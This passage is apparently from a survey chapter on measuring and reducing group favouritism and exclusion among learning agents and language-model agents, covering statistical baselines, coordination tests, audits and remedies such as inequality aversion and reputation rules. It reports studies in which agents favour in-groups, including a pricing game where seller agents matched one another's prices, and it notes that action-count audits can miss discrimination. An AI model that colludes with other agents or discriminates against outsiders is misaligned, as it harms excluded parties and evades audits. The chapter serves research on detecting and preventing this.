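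### Choices between two partners

The most direct measure of recognition is a two-way choice. Köster and colleagues ended each probe trial when the agent interacted with one of the two immobile figures, or after 1,000 steps. They placed the figures at random so that a habit of turning left wouldn't be mistaken for a preference. They ran an average of about 50 trials per 30 million training steps. With that many trials, an agent indifferent to colour will usually pick its own colour 36% to 64% of the time, so a small bias shows up only in averages over many agents or stretches of training. The choice can also be about whom to believe. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) study in-group favouritism in language-model agents that play a persona and face contradictory information.

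Agents that seem to prefer red figures may be responding to something else that correlates with red. An experimenter can test this by swapping the marks and changing nothing else. Del Giudice and colleagues did this by giving agents false family names, and the agents took sides according to those names.

Hiding group labels is less informative if the agents already know one another. Chen's agents favoured their own group even with the labels hidden, because their logs recorded which group each named peer belonged to. Renaming familiar peers, as Chen also did, stops agents from using those records. Combining renaming with shown or hidden labels produced the following pattern on most models.

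| | Familiar names | Fresh aliases |
|---|---|---|
| Labels shown | Favouritism | About the same favouritism |
| Labels hidden | Favouritism | Almost none |

With labels shown, the aliases made no real difference for eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models and shifted the others by at most 1.4 points. The agents could use either clue, and the bias disappeared only when they had neither. An experimenter who hid only the labels might have concluded that the agents' attachment to their group did not depend on labels.

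Tests of agents that see pixels need the same precaution. Köster and colleagues ran some simulations in which each agent had a distinctive pixel. They measured colour bias in those runs using figures without such a pixel, so the tested agent couldn't respond to a known individual.

Asking agents about their loyalties is a poor substitute for these tests. In one of Chen's experiments, a rival group excluded and robbed the agent's own group, and a neutral third group was available. None of the agents running on gpt-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra said they would leave their group, but when they could leave by giving up 3 of their 10 points, all of them did.

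### What eight agents would do by chance

Probe trials measure one agent's preference outside normal play. To see whether members of a group seek each other out during the game, researchers count interactions and compare the counts with chance. Six red agents and two blue ones form

$$\binom{6}{2}=15\ \text{red pairs},\qquad \binom{2}{2}=1\ \text{blue pair},\qquad 6\times2=12\ \text{mixed pairs},$$

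or 28 pairs in all. If every pair is equally likely to interact, 15/28 of the interactions should be between red agents, 1/28 between the blue agents and 12/28 mixed.

For their 6:2 games, Köster and colleagues divided each category's share of the interactions by 30/44, 2/44 or 12/44, so that a ratio of 1 would mean chance. They counted each same-colour pair twice, once from each side, but each mixed pair only once. Counting every pair twice would give 30/56, 2/56 and 24/56, the same shares as counting every pair once (15/28, 1/28 and 12/28).

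| Pair | Chance share, 28 pairs | Chance share, Köster and colleagues | To convert their ratio, multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the majority | 53.6% | 68.2% | 1.27 |
| Both in the minority | 3.6% | 4.5% | 1.27 |
| Mixed | 42.9% | 27.3% | 0.64 |

The right baseline depends on how the program logged interactions. If it treated all pairs alike, the 28-pair baseline is correct, and the published ratios understate the bias. With the published baseline, agents that interacted at random would score 0.79 within colours and 1.57 across them, which would look like a preference for the other colour. Converting the published ratios to the 28-pair baseline doubles the same-colour ratios relative to the mixed ratio. For example, if 280 interactions consisted of 200 between majority agents, 15 between the two minority agents and 65 mixed ones, the ratios would be 1.33, 1.50 and 0.54 with the 28-pair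 baseline, but 1.05, 1.18 and 0.85 with the published one.

If the program instead logged same-colour interactions from both sides and mixed-colour ones from only one side, the published baseline is correct, and the 28-pair baseline would make random agents look biased, with ratios of 1.27 within colours and 0.64 between colours.

Köster and colleagues say in their methods section that they first averaged the interactions in each category, which allows a third reading. If they averaged over pairs, each category's chance share is one third and neither baseline fits. Random agents would then score 0.49 for the majority, 7.33 for the minority and 1.22 for mixed pairs on the published scale. The wording leaves the correct reading unclear, but readers can check the logging convention in the data and analysis code that Köster and colleagues have released.

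The majority's preference for its own colour holds under all three readings, because its published ratio was higher than the mixed one and random agents would not produce that difference under any of them. The minority's preference is less certain, since random agents would also produce it under the third reading. The probe trials don't depend on which reading is correct, because their chance level is one half.

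All these baselines also assume that every pair is equally likely to meet, which is wrong if some agents are more active or stay in the same corner. A safer method keeps the recorded interactions and reassigns the colours. Two blue agents can be chosen from eight in 28 ways, so the experimenter can check how many of the other assignments give at least as much same-colour interaction as the real one. Even the most extreme result from a single game would occur by chance 1 time in 28 (3.6%), so strong evidence requires many games.

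The interaction counts also don't show which agents' preferences produced them, because even the evenly trained agents interacted more with their own colour once they were among biased agents.

### Replacing one member

Two red agents that often interact may still gain nothing from acting together. The test for coordination, as outlined earlier, is to replace one of them with an equally skilled stranger. Learning has to be off, so that nobody adapts during the test. Since no two agents are exactly equal in skill, it helps to train two teams separately and mix them. Let $R_{XX}$ and $R_{YY}$ be the joint harvests of two agents from team X and two from team Y, and let $R_{XY}$ be the average joint harvest of mixed pairs. The loss from mixing is

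$$D=\frac{R_{XX}+R_{YY}}{2}-R_{XY}.$$

Suppose the pair from X collects 200 apples and the pair from Y collects 160. If each agent's skill simply adds to the total, mixed pairs should collect 180. If they collect 140, the shortfall is $D=40$, and differences in skill don't explain it.

A positive $D$ shows that the partners had adapted to each other, but not that they recognised a group. They may have learned only compatible habits, such as guarding opposite doors. The experimenter can repeat the test with strangers of each colour, and if the pair loses less with a red stranger than with an equally skilled blue one, colour contributes to the coordination.

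A $D$ of zero doesn't rule out coordination either, because separately trained teams may have learned the same arrangement, so a stranger would fit in at once. In the guarding game, replacing one of the three red guards with a competent stranger would then change nothing. If the replacement never guarded, the blue agents would get in, and the two remaining guards would drop from 3.5 units to 1.5. Swapping in an equally skilled stranger therefore tests whether members depend on particular partners, while swapping in an idle one tests whether they depend on having a partner at all.

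### Similar agents and shared histories

Agents that share a model or a history can seem to coordinate when each is only responding to the same events. Suppose two copies of a model share a server. Each requests it with probability 0.9 after a quiet round and 0.1 after an overload, and the two kinds of round are equally common. Each copy requests half the time. If their requests were unrelated, both would request in 25% of rounds, but they actually do so in

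$$\tfrac12(0.9)^2+\tfrac12(0.1)^2=41\%$$

of rounds, which is a correlation of 0.64. Among rounds that follow a quiet one, both request 81% of the time, exactly what two independent agents with a probability of 0.9 would do. Comparing only rounds with the same history therefore removes the correlation.

In practice the copies also share training and instructions, and an experimenter can't list everything in them that might matter. Replacing one copy with a different model doesn't solve this, because the new pair would probably move together less often whether the original pair had been coordinating or only reasoning alike.

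To distinguish agents that follow one another from agents that reach the same choice independently, an experimenter can change what one agent does or sees while leaving the rest of its partner's information unchanged. In Anthropic's pricing game, sellers matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list. An experimenter could show one seller an altered list. A seller that follows its competitors would match the false prices, while one that had calculated the same price independently would keep its own.

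In a game with limited capacity, the experimenter could override two agents so that one makes a request in place of the other. This changes who makes the request but keeps total demand the same. If a third agent responds differently when its supposed ally is the one that doesn't request, it is responding to that ally. Mori and Johnson's agents saw only attendance totals, so they couldn't have detected this change.

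Such a response may not be friendly, since an agent may watch a rival as closely as an ally. It is evidence of an alliance only if it also helps the partner, as when a guard moves to cover a door its partner has left.

### The outsiders' harvest with and without the group

Comparing average harvests by colour is a useful start, but it can't establish harm, because the red agents may just be better pickers. The measure $H$ avoids this problem if other agents take the group's place in the comparison run. If the experimenter removes the three red agents without replacing them, the blue agents also gain from having fewer competitors.

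Suppose each blue agent collects 20 apples with the red group present, 100 when three equally skilled agents that ignore colour replace it, and 190 when nobody does. Removing the group appears to show a loss of 170 apples:

$$190-20=\underbrace{(190-100)}_{\text{ordinary competition}}+\underbrace{(100-20)}_{\text{the group's effect}}=90+80.$$

Only the 80 apples count towards $H$. The runs being compared should use the same apple positions and random numbers, so that a poor orchard in one set of runs isn't mistaken for exclusion.

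The experimenter can test whether the members cause this harm together by adding them one at a time. In the guarding game, the blue agents still get 2 units each when one or two red agents guard, but nothing when three do, so all of the harm depends on the three guarding together. If each red agent instead caused about a third of the loss, the harm would look more like the work of three separate aggressors, even if they all fired only on blue agents.

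### What action counts miss

An auditor of language-model agents may have only a log of their actions. Lee tested how much an auditor can learn from such a log, using the 500-turn simulations in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*. Twenty agents each carried one of two invented labels, Kappa or Tilon. In every turn, the program paired one agent with another at random, and the first agent chose how to treat the second. A compliment raised trust between the two by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, cooperation raised it by 0.20, and a neutral reply left it unchanged. The agents could also offer an alliance, criticise or gossip. They couldn't choose their partners, so they could discriminate only in how they treated the partners they were given.

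Lee ran six open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times in each condition. With labels hidden, trust in the in-group and the out-group differed by less than 0.008 on average. With labels visible, agents trusted their in-group more, by 0.014 for OLMo and up to 0.100 for Qwen3. (Chen cites Lee for a bias that survives hidden labels, but the May 2026 version of Lee's study reports the opposite.)

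Lee objects to auditing agents by counting how often they choose each action. No model criticised or gossiped more when the labels became visible, and no action's share of LLaMA's choices changed by more than 0.6 percentage points. The bias appeared only when Lee sorted the actions by recipient. The table below shows LLaMA's figures from another condition, which limited how often agents could cooperate. The last column combines the two groups.

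| LLaMA's action | Towards in-group | Towards out-group | All turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliment | 96.2% | 90.9% | 93.4% |
| Neutral reply | 3.7% | 9.0% | 6.5% |

A model that complimented everyone 93.4% of the time would produce the same total. Qwen3 discriminated much more strongly. With labels visible, it gave neutral replies to the out-group about 30 percentage points more often than to the in-group.

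Lee somewhat overstates the case in calling this discrimination invisible to standard action-log audits. The action counts differed significantly between hidden and visible labels for all six models, though with 10,000 turns per condition even tiny differences are significant, and Lee's test wrongly treats turns within one run as independent. But for Qwen3 and Falcon, the shares of some actions changed by nearly 10 percentage points, which an auditor could notice by comparing against a run with hidden labels. The comparison would show that the labels had changed the agents' behaviour, but not which group had suffered.

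The agents' stated reasons are another clue. Agents mentioned Kappa or Tilon in at most about 1% of cases when labels were hidden and in 7% to 31% when labels were visible, depending on the model. Even with visible labels, most of the reasons didn't mention a group.

An agent has nine in-group peers among 19 others, so by chance 47.4% of its partners belong to its own group, not half. Lee also applies this baseline to blocked attempts at cooperation. Agents in the condition with limited cooperation sometimes tried to cooperate after using up their allowance, and the program turned these attempts into neutral replies. If more than 47.4% of the blocked attempts were aimed at the in-group, the agents were trying to favour it in a way that the completed actions don't show.

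The same small imbalance affects Lee's measure of clustering, network assortativity. It is positive when links of high trust mostly join agents with the same label. Lee treats zero as chance, but if links ignore labels, its expected value is about

$$\frac{9/19-1/2}{1-1/2}=-\frac1{19}\approx-0.053.$$

The runs with hidden labels scored close to the chance baseline, between −0.048 and −0.070. With visible labels, four models still had negative scores, but Gemma's was −0.006 and Mistral's −0.012, so their networks were more clustered than chance would predict. Only OLMo, at −0.042, stayed near the baseline.

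Lee describes the trust gap as small differences that compound over 500 turns. But twenty agents form 190 pairs, so each pair met only 2.6 times on average. For Qwen3, an interaction raised trust by 0.054 more within groups than across them. Adding that difference over 2.6 meetings gives a gap of 0.14, which is more than the 0.100 Lee measured. The gap was still growing when the runs ended, but these results can be explained without compounding.

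Lee's study detects recognition well but provides less evidence of coordination, because the program chose each agent's partners and the study measured trust rather than how much harvest outsiders lost.

### Measures for a whole population

An audit that tests each agent separately can also miss how the agents behave as a group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) report in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction among language models can magnify individual biases, create new ones or overturn individual preferences, and that these effects change nonlinearly with the number of agents.

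Caticha and colleagues offer a way to describe such results in their model of agents that exchange opinions and learn whom to trust. They borrow the idea of an order parameter from physics, where it means a number that summarises how the parts of a large system line up. For each pair of agents $I$ and $J$, they compute three quantities. The opinion overlap $\rho_{IJ}$ runs from −1 for opposite views to 1 for identical ones. Mutual trust $\bar\eta_{IJ}$ runs from −1 for complete distrust to 1 for complete trust. The label overlap $G_{IJ}$ is 1 if the two share a label and −1 if they don't. Each order parameter multiplies two of these quantities for every pair and averages the results. For trust and labels among $N$ agents, this gives

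$$R_{\mu,c}=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{I<J}G_{IJ}\,\bar\eta_{IJ},$$

which is high when trust follows the labels. In the same way, $R_{w,\mu}$ combines opinion with trust and is high when agents trust those they agree with, while $R_{c,w}$ combines labels with opinion and is high when opinions follow the labels. Caticha and colleagues varied how strong the label bias was and how many agents had it, and found four collective states.

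| Collective state | Trust and opinion | Trust and label | Opinion and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps unrelated to the labels | Positive | Near zero | Near zero |
| Discrimination, with opinions split by label | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Discrimination, without opinions split by label | Positive | Positive | Near zero |
| Agents favour the other group | Near zero | Negative | Near zero |

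The first state appears when bias is weak or rare. Agents still divide into hostile camps, but chance differences at the start determine which camp each agent joins. An observer who saw only the hostility might mistake it for discrimination. In the last state, agents distrust their own group and trust the other. Two red agents may then distrust each other while both trust the same blue agent, so these relations don't fit into consistent camps.

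The two discriminatory states show why testing one agent isn't enough. In one example, every agent had a bias of strength 0.5, and opinions came to follow the labels, with $R_{c,w}$ at about 0.60. In another, half the agents had a bias of strength 1 and the rest had none, and $R_{c,w}$ was only 0.03. It remained at that level after a million interactions per ordered pair, so this state wasn't an early stage of the first. Tests on single agents could measure the strength of the bias, but the outcome also depends on how many agents have it and which issues they discuss.

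These averages need a chance baseline as well, especially in small groups. Take the six red agents and two blue ones again, and suppose they all trust one another completely. There are 16 same-colour pairs and 12 mixed ones, so

$$R_{\mu,c}=\frac{16-12}{28}\approx0.14,$$

although nobody discriminates. With four agents of each colour, the same universal trust gives −0.14. Caticha and colleagues warn that their averages aren't centred, so a value of zero doesn't prove that two quantities are unrelated. Subtracting the product of average trust and average label overlap would correct both examples to zero. In their own populations of 100 agents, the imbalance is much smaller.

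Caticha and colleagues could read each simulated agent's trust directly from its internal numbers. With language-model agents, an auditor would have to ask the agents about their trust or infer it from their behaviour. Caticha and colleagues leave the test on populations of such agents to future work.

The model covers only opinions. Its agents don't harvest anything and can't keep each other from food, so even complete discrimination in trust deprives no agent of food. In an orchard game, an experimenter could replace trust with how often two agents spare each other when one has a clear shot. The trust-and-label measure would then show whether sparing correlates with colour across the whole population, but the experimenter would still need a comparison run to find out what the blue agents lose.

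## What reduces group exploitation

An experimenter who can measure recognition, coordination and harm separately can also try to change them separately. Red agents that can't tell who is red can't selectively spare one another, and if guarding the corner earns them no reward, training doesn't reinforce it. A supply that nobody can block protects the blue agents even when the red ones cooperate. But most experiments on such remedies used agents without groups and measured cooperation in general, so we can only infer that their results apply to the red agents.

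### Hiding marks and mixing partners

Hiding group labels is the simplest remedy, and it works when agents have no other way to tell who belongs to their group. In Lee's simulations, the gap in trust between in-group and out-group almost vanished once the labels were hidden. Chen's agents kept favouring their group without labels because they remembered which named peers belonged to it. Both experiments tested group recognition, but neither included a shared resource that outsiders could lose.

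When colour is hidden, agents can quickly learn to infer a neighbour's group from its behaviour. Suppose red agents have trained together and enter the corner from the left 80% of the time, while blue agents do so 20% of the time. A red agent has two red and three blue agents around it, so the odds that an unmarked neighbour is red start at 2 to 3. Each time that neighbour enters from the left, the odds are multiplied by four. After two such entries they are 32 to 3, a probability of 91%. If the agent has a memory, hiding the colour has delayed recognition by two observations.

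Shuffling the colours before every game has the same weakness. It stops agents from carrying a colour preference from one game to the next, but the red agents keep their shared habits. To remove those, the experimenter also has to shuffle the training partners, so that no fixed set of agents develops its own way of playing.

Mixing partners also gives agents more experience with outsiders, which reduced colour bias in the experiment by Köster and colleagues. Both sides gained from every interaction in that experiment, but contact may not be rewarding in an orchard with beams. The simplified learner moves its estimate for a colour a tenth of the way towards each new reward. If a peaceful meeting is worth 1, a hit is worth −1, and 70% of meetings with outsiders end in a hit, the average reward from meeting an outsider is −0.4.

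| Meetings with outsiders | Average estimate if contact is rewarding | Average estimate if 70% end in a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.34 | −0.14 |
| 40 | 0.99 | −0.39 |

More contact makes the second learner more hostile, and its estimate is correct. Mixing the groups therefore has to be combined with tasks in which red and blue agents earn more together, such as holding a room as a mixed pair.

### Aversion to inequality

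Another approach leaves recognition alone and changes what agents gain from exploiting others. Hughes and colleagues adapted a model from behavioural economics in which a player dislikes unequal outcomes. With $N$ players, the agent learns from a subjective reward

$$u_i=r_i-\frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j-e_i,0)-\frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i-e_j,0).$$

The weight $\alpha$ penalises the agent for having less than others, which the researchers compare to envy, and $\beta$ penalises it for having more, which they compare to guilt. Since players rarely collect apples at the same moment, the penalties are based on a running total $e_j$ of each player's rewards, in which rewards count for less as they get older. Every agent can see all the running totals.

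The penalties work partly because they come early. Without them, an agent that takes too many apples learns the consequences only when the trees fail, hundreds of steps later. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared.

Five agents played two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river. Groups in which every agent had the guilt penalty found a solution where two of them did most of the cleaning. Envy didn't help. In Harvest, which resembles the orchard, guilt helped only a little. Envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it, because that agent fined those who took too much.

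Each successful fine took 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target, a combined loss equal to the reward from 51 apples. The researchers call the resulting cooperation grossly inefficient. Envy can also be destructive without any useful effect. In a small side experiment, one agent had half as many apples as another and could press a button that removed whatever the other hadn't yet collected. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples.

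None of these agents belonged to groups. Under the formula, each agent compares itself with all the others, and the formula's effect on exploitation depends on this. In the guarding game, three red guards net 3.5 units each and three blue agents get nothing. If one guard stops, it and each blue agent get 2 units, and the other two guards get 1.5 each. The table shows the subjective reward in a single round, without running totals, for a guard with the guilt penalty.

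| The guard compares itself with | If it keeps guarding | If it stops | It prefers to stop when |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five other agents | $3.5-2.1\beta$ | $2-0.2\beta$ | $\beta>0.79$ |
| The other two red agents | $3.5$ | $2-0.5\beta$ | Never |

A strong enough aversion to inequality breaks up the alliance if the guard takes the blue agents into account. If the guard considers only its own group, the same aversion holds the alliance together, because the three guards are equal and leaving would put the other two at a disadvantage. Hughes and colleagues had their best results with $\beta=0.05$, but a steady gap adds up in their running totals, so the same weight has a larger effect there than it would here.

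The effect of envy also depends on whom an agent compares itself with. With $\alpha=5$, the value that worked best, an excluded blue agent that compares itself with everyone has a subjective reward of −10.5 and a strong incentive to end the exclusion. If it compares itself only with other blue agents, it sees three equal harvests of zero, and the penalty disappears. A designer who adds envy therefore has to make sure that agents also compare themselves with those outside their group, even ones they can't currently see.

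### Varied social preferences

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave each agent a target for how rewards should be divided between itself and the rest. They express the division as an angle,

$$\theta=\arctan\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{own reward}}\right),$$

and subtract a penalty from the agent's reward that grows with the distance between the actual angle and its target. The target is called the agent's social value orientation. An agent with a target of 0° wants everything for itself, one with 45° wants equal shares, and one with 90° wants everything to go to others.

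Each trained population had 30 agents, five of which played in any one game. Some populations had a single target and others had targets spread around an average. The table compares total returns and equality in Cleanup and in a version of Harvest with separate patches.

| Targets in the population | Harvest return | Harvest equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
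| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |

In Harvest, the populations of pure altruists collected the most apples but divided them very unequally. Every agent preferred that the others have the apples, so a few specialised in eating them while the rest chose to hold back. An observer who saw only the harvest figures might mistake those few for exploiters.

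McKee and colleagues conclude that variety prevents this specialisation. But their best varied populations differ from the altruists in average target as well as in variety, and they trained no population in which every agent had a target of 75°. At 45°, where they trained both varied and uniform populations, variety raised the Harvest return by about 100 points, less than half the standard deviation among the varied populations, and both kinds failed at Cleanup. The table shows that generous preferences help, but it is weaker evidence that variety does.

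This experiment also tested only general cooperation, and the angle can hide exploitation, as the inequality penalty can. If a red guard has 3.5 units and the other five agents average 1.4, its angle is 22°, so a target of 45° would penalise it. If the guard averages only over its own group, that average is also 3.5, so the angle is 45° and the guard meets its fairness target while the blue agents get nothing.

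### Punishment that adapts

Peer punishment can make exploitation unprofitable, but some agent has to give up reward to carry it out. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this loss in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*. Each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would hurt it most. It treats an action as defection if the network gives that action more than an even share of the probability, and it fines worse defections more heavily. If its fines failed to reduce defection in six of the past ten periods, the agent punishes only 40% of later defections.

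In the Coin Game, two agents each earn a point for any coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Agents with the full method learned to leave each other's coins alone. Further tests used three larger games, first with the full method and then with one part removed at a time. The figures are the total reward from each game.

| Version | Coin Game | Clearing snow | Stag hunt | Foraging |
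|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Punishes every defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |
| Untrained predictor | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |

Identifying the harmful action accounts for nearly all the benefit. Adjusting how often to punish made almost no difference among agents that learned to cooperate, because they soon did little that warranted punishment. It mattered against opponents with fixed behavior, where it saved the punisher from paying for useless fines. The totals leave out the fines and the cost of imposing them, so they overstate what agents kept during training.

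The method defines defection as whatever harms the punisher, regardless of whether the rule being enforced is fair. A red guard is harmed most when a blue agent enters the corner. If one blue agent gets in, it takes 3 units and each guard's net income falls from 3.5 to 2.5. If each fine takes $\delta$ from its target, three guards can keep the blue agent out when their combined fines exceed the 3 units it would take ($3\delta>3$). A fine above 1 therefore helps to enforce the exclusion.

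The blue agents can use the same method against the guards. Guarding earns each red agent 1.5 units more than stopping would, so fines from all three blue agents make it unprofitable once $3\delta>1.5$, or $\delta>0.5$. Moderate fines thus favour the outsiders in this example, but only if the outsiders can impose them. In Tang and colleagues' setup, an agent can punish only those it can see. If a wall hides the guards, or a beam has removed the blue agents from play, only the insiders can punish.

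### Agents can enforce arbitrary rules

Some designs reward agents for punishing what the rest of the group punishes, so an agent can earn the reward even if the rule it enforces serves no purpose. Tang and colleagues tested one such design in the Coin Game, and its two agents ended up punishing every action and collecting very few points.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied taboos enforced by punishment in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022). Their agents foraged for berries, including one kind that poisoned them after a delay. Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berry better when eating it was taboo and others punished violations. Adding a second taboo, on a harmless berry, improved the results further because it gave agents more practice at enforcing rules. Agents lost some food by avoiding the harmless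 berry, but they gained more by learning sooner to respect the useful taboo.

The same practice could support exclusion. To a learner, "fire on anyone who eats the last apple" and "fire on any blue agent in the corner" both link something visible to a punishment. The second may even be easier to learn, since colour is easier to see than the state of a patch. The berry experiment showed that agents can learn to enforce a rule with no benefit of its own, but it didn't include groups, so it gives no reason to expect agents to favour rules that protect outsiders.

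### Reputation rules for two groups

If agents will enforce almost any rule, the designer's choice of rule matters a great deal. *Fairness and Cooperation between Independent Reinforcement Learners through Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024) compared rules in a population with a visible majority and minority. One agent, the donor, can give up 1 point so that another, the recipient, gains 10. Everyone knows whether the recipient's reputation is good or bad and whether the recipient belongs to the donor's group. An outside judge then updates the donor's reputation by a fixed rule. The four best-known rules differ in how they judge donors who help, or refuse to help, recipients with bad reputations.

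| What the donor did | Stern judging | Simple standing | Image scoring | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good agent | Good | Good | Good | Good |
| Refused a good agent | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Helped a bad agent | Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Refused a bad agent | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |

An agent can refuse to cooperate with a defector and keep its good reputation under stern judging, but under image scoring the refusal damages its reputation and makes it look like a defector too. A judge can also apply one rule within groups and another between them, which gives 256 possible combinations.

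The population had 45 majority agents and 5 minority agents, all independent Q-learners. Smit and Santos ran each simulation for 250,000 interactions and repeated it 50 times. They measured how often donors helped, and defined fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's.

This second measure is essential when the groups differ in size. If every agent helps all members of its own group and nobody else, a majority agent gets help from 44 of the 49 others, while a minority agent gets help from only 4.

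| Group sizes | Interactions in which the donor helps | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 45 and 5 | 82% | 0.09 |
| 25 and 25 | 49% | 1.00 |

Both groups in the first row follow the same rule, and most interactions are cooperative, yet the minority earns one eleventh of what the majority earns. A rule that treats groups equally can therefore produce unequal results.

Stern judging produced high cooperation and fairness among the learners when applied both within and between groups. When the judge used stern judging within groups and image scoring between them, some populations still learned to cooperate fairly, but they often ended in a state where only the majority benefited. This is likely because image scoring, the weaker rule, then determines nearly all of a minority agent's reputation. It applies to 45 of that agent's 49 possible recipients, but to only 5 of a majority agent's.

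*Learning Fair Cooperation in Systems of Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2023), an earlier version of the work, tested rules that openly favour one's own group, for example by giving a good reputation only to agents that help their own group. These rules led to unfair cooperation. Even under a rule that ignored groups, agents could learn to cooperate faster with members of the majority.

The fullest version is *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (Smit and Santos, 2024), which also calculated which combinations of rule and behaviour would be stable, meaning that no agent could gain by changing. When the majority defects, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, but the majority can keep cooperating when the minority defects. Some rules that favour the in-group were compatible with fairly high cooperation and fairness,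 provided the agents' own behaviour favoured the out-group. Learning agents reached fair cooperation under fewer rules than the calculation allowed. When the benefit of help was small relative to its cost, they needed some cooperative agents at the start.

This is the experiment on remedies that comes closest to group exploitation, because its agents learn from their own rewards, can see fixed groups and can leave outsiders worse off. But each donor decides alone, and no shared supply runs out. The rule also depends on a judge who sees every interaction and tells everyone the result. Smit and Santos cite earlier work by Kessinger and colleagues in which cooperation could collapse when reputation information stayed inside each group.

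### Leaving the division to a planner

When a planner hands out the resource, no agent can exclude another by blocking its access, and the allocation rule determines who gets what. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), groups of four people shared a pool of 200 units. In each round, the planner divided some or all of the pool among them, and each person chose how much to return and how much to keep. Returned units grew by 40%, up to the pool's limit of 200.

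The researchers first tried simple rules. If $R$ is the size of the pool and $c_i$ what player $i$ returned in the previous round, the player receives

$$w\,\frac{R}{4}+(1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

With $w=1$, everyone got an equal share, so players could keep everything without reducing their own next share, and the pool usually collapsed. With $w=0$, shares were proportional to past returns, so a player that returned nothing once received nothing in the next round, had nothing to return, and was permanently excluded.

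Koster and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train a planner on simulated players that imitated people. They rewarded the planner for the total that players kept. New groups of people played under each rule for up to 40 rounds.

| Allocation | Games that ended with all four players still active |
|---|---|
| Equal | 5% |
| Half equal, half proportional | 30% |
| Proportional | 0% |
| Learned planner | About 36% |

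Players under the planner kept about two and a half times as much as those under the proportional rule, with less inequality. The planner shut out players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then offered them a generous share to bring them back.

Its policy was hard to explain to the players, so the researchers replaced it with the formula above and $w=(R/200)^{22}$. The large exponent makes shares almost proportional until the pool is nearly full.

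| Units in the pool | Weight on equal shares | Units for a player that returned nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.1 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 50 |

An excluded player thus gets a real chance to return once the others have rebuilt the pool. In a test with new players, the formula did about as well as the original planner and divided the gains more equally. A planner later retrained on more data earned somewhat more in total, but players judged the formula fairer and easier to understand.

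*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) studies the problem in a network of 50 simulated agents. Each agent shares a local pool with its neighbours and takes part in theirs, but can contribute only if it has enough resources. The agents copy successful neighbours instead of learning from their own rewards. Equal allocation drove cooperation to almost zero. Proportional allocation kept it at about one half, but with a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, of about 0.65. In networks with a few highly connected agents, a learned planner raised cooperation to nearly 1 and lowered the Gini coefficient to about 0.3.

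That planner failed in all eight training attempts without simpler rules to imitate early on, and succeeded in seven of eight with them. On new networks and over much longer runs, cooperation sometimes broke down again while inequality rose. A simpler rule that Oin and colleagues derived from the planner's behaviour was more robust. It lets poorly connected agents keep more of their own pool when resources are moderate, and shares rich pools around the best-connected agents more equally.

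Neither study included groups. The rules in both could still help outsiders, because a temporary exclusion does less damage than a permanent one and a poorly connected agent may well belong to an excluded group. But both planners try to maximize a total. In the invented orchard, the total harvest is 750 apples when the red group excludes the blue agents and 600 when all six agents show some restraint. A planner rewarded for total apples would choose exclusion if these were its only options. To protect outsiders, its reward would have to depend on what the worse-off group receives.

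### Reserved shares and open layouts

A simpler safeguard reserves a fixed amount for each agent and lets them compete for the rest. In the guarding game, let $s$ be the number of units that each of the six agents receives whatever happens. The guards can capture only the remaining $12-6s$ units, so each nets

$$s+\frac{12-6s}{3}-0.5=3.5-s.$$

Without guarding, each agent gets 2 units. The red agents stop gaining from guarding once $s$ reaches 1.5, when three quarters of the supply is reserved. A smaller reserve leaves them an incentive to guard but reduces the blue agents' losses. With $s=1$, each blue agent loses 1 unit instead of 2.

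A guaranteed share can lead to collapse, as it did under equal allocation, where people received a quarter of the pool however they behaved and so had little reason to replenish it. Reserving trees instead of apples avoids this, because an agent that strips its own trees bears the whole loss. The equivalent on a server is a rota. Four agents that take turns using two places never overload the server, whereas agents that each request a place at random with probability $C/N$ overload it in almost a third of rounds. But a reserved place or tree goes unused when its owner doesn't need it.

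The layout can protect access without assigning anything. Suppose each entrance to the corner needs its own guard, and guarding still costs 0.5 units.

| Entrances | Net income of each guard | Compared with not guarding |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.5 more |
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 more |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.1 less |

With five entrances, even a perfectly coordinated group does better to leave them open. In the commons experiments of Perolat and colleagues, extra entrances similarly kept an early lead from becoming permanent. Those experiments tested individuals defending territories, though, and a group could respond to a more open map by dividing the entrances among its members. The calculation for reserved shares is also an argument from incentives, and a test would need learners with fixed groups.

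### What is lost when a group breaks up

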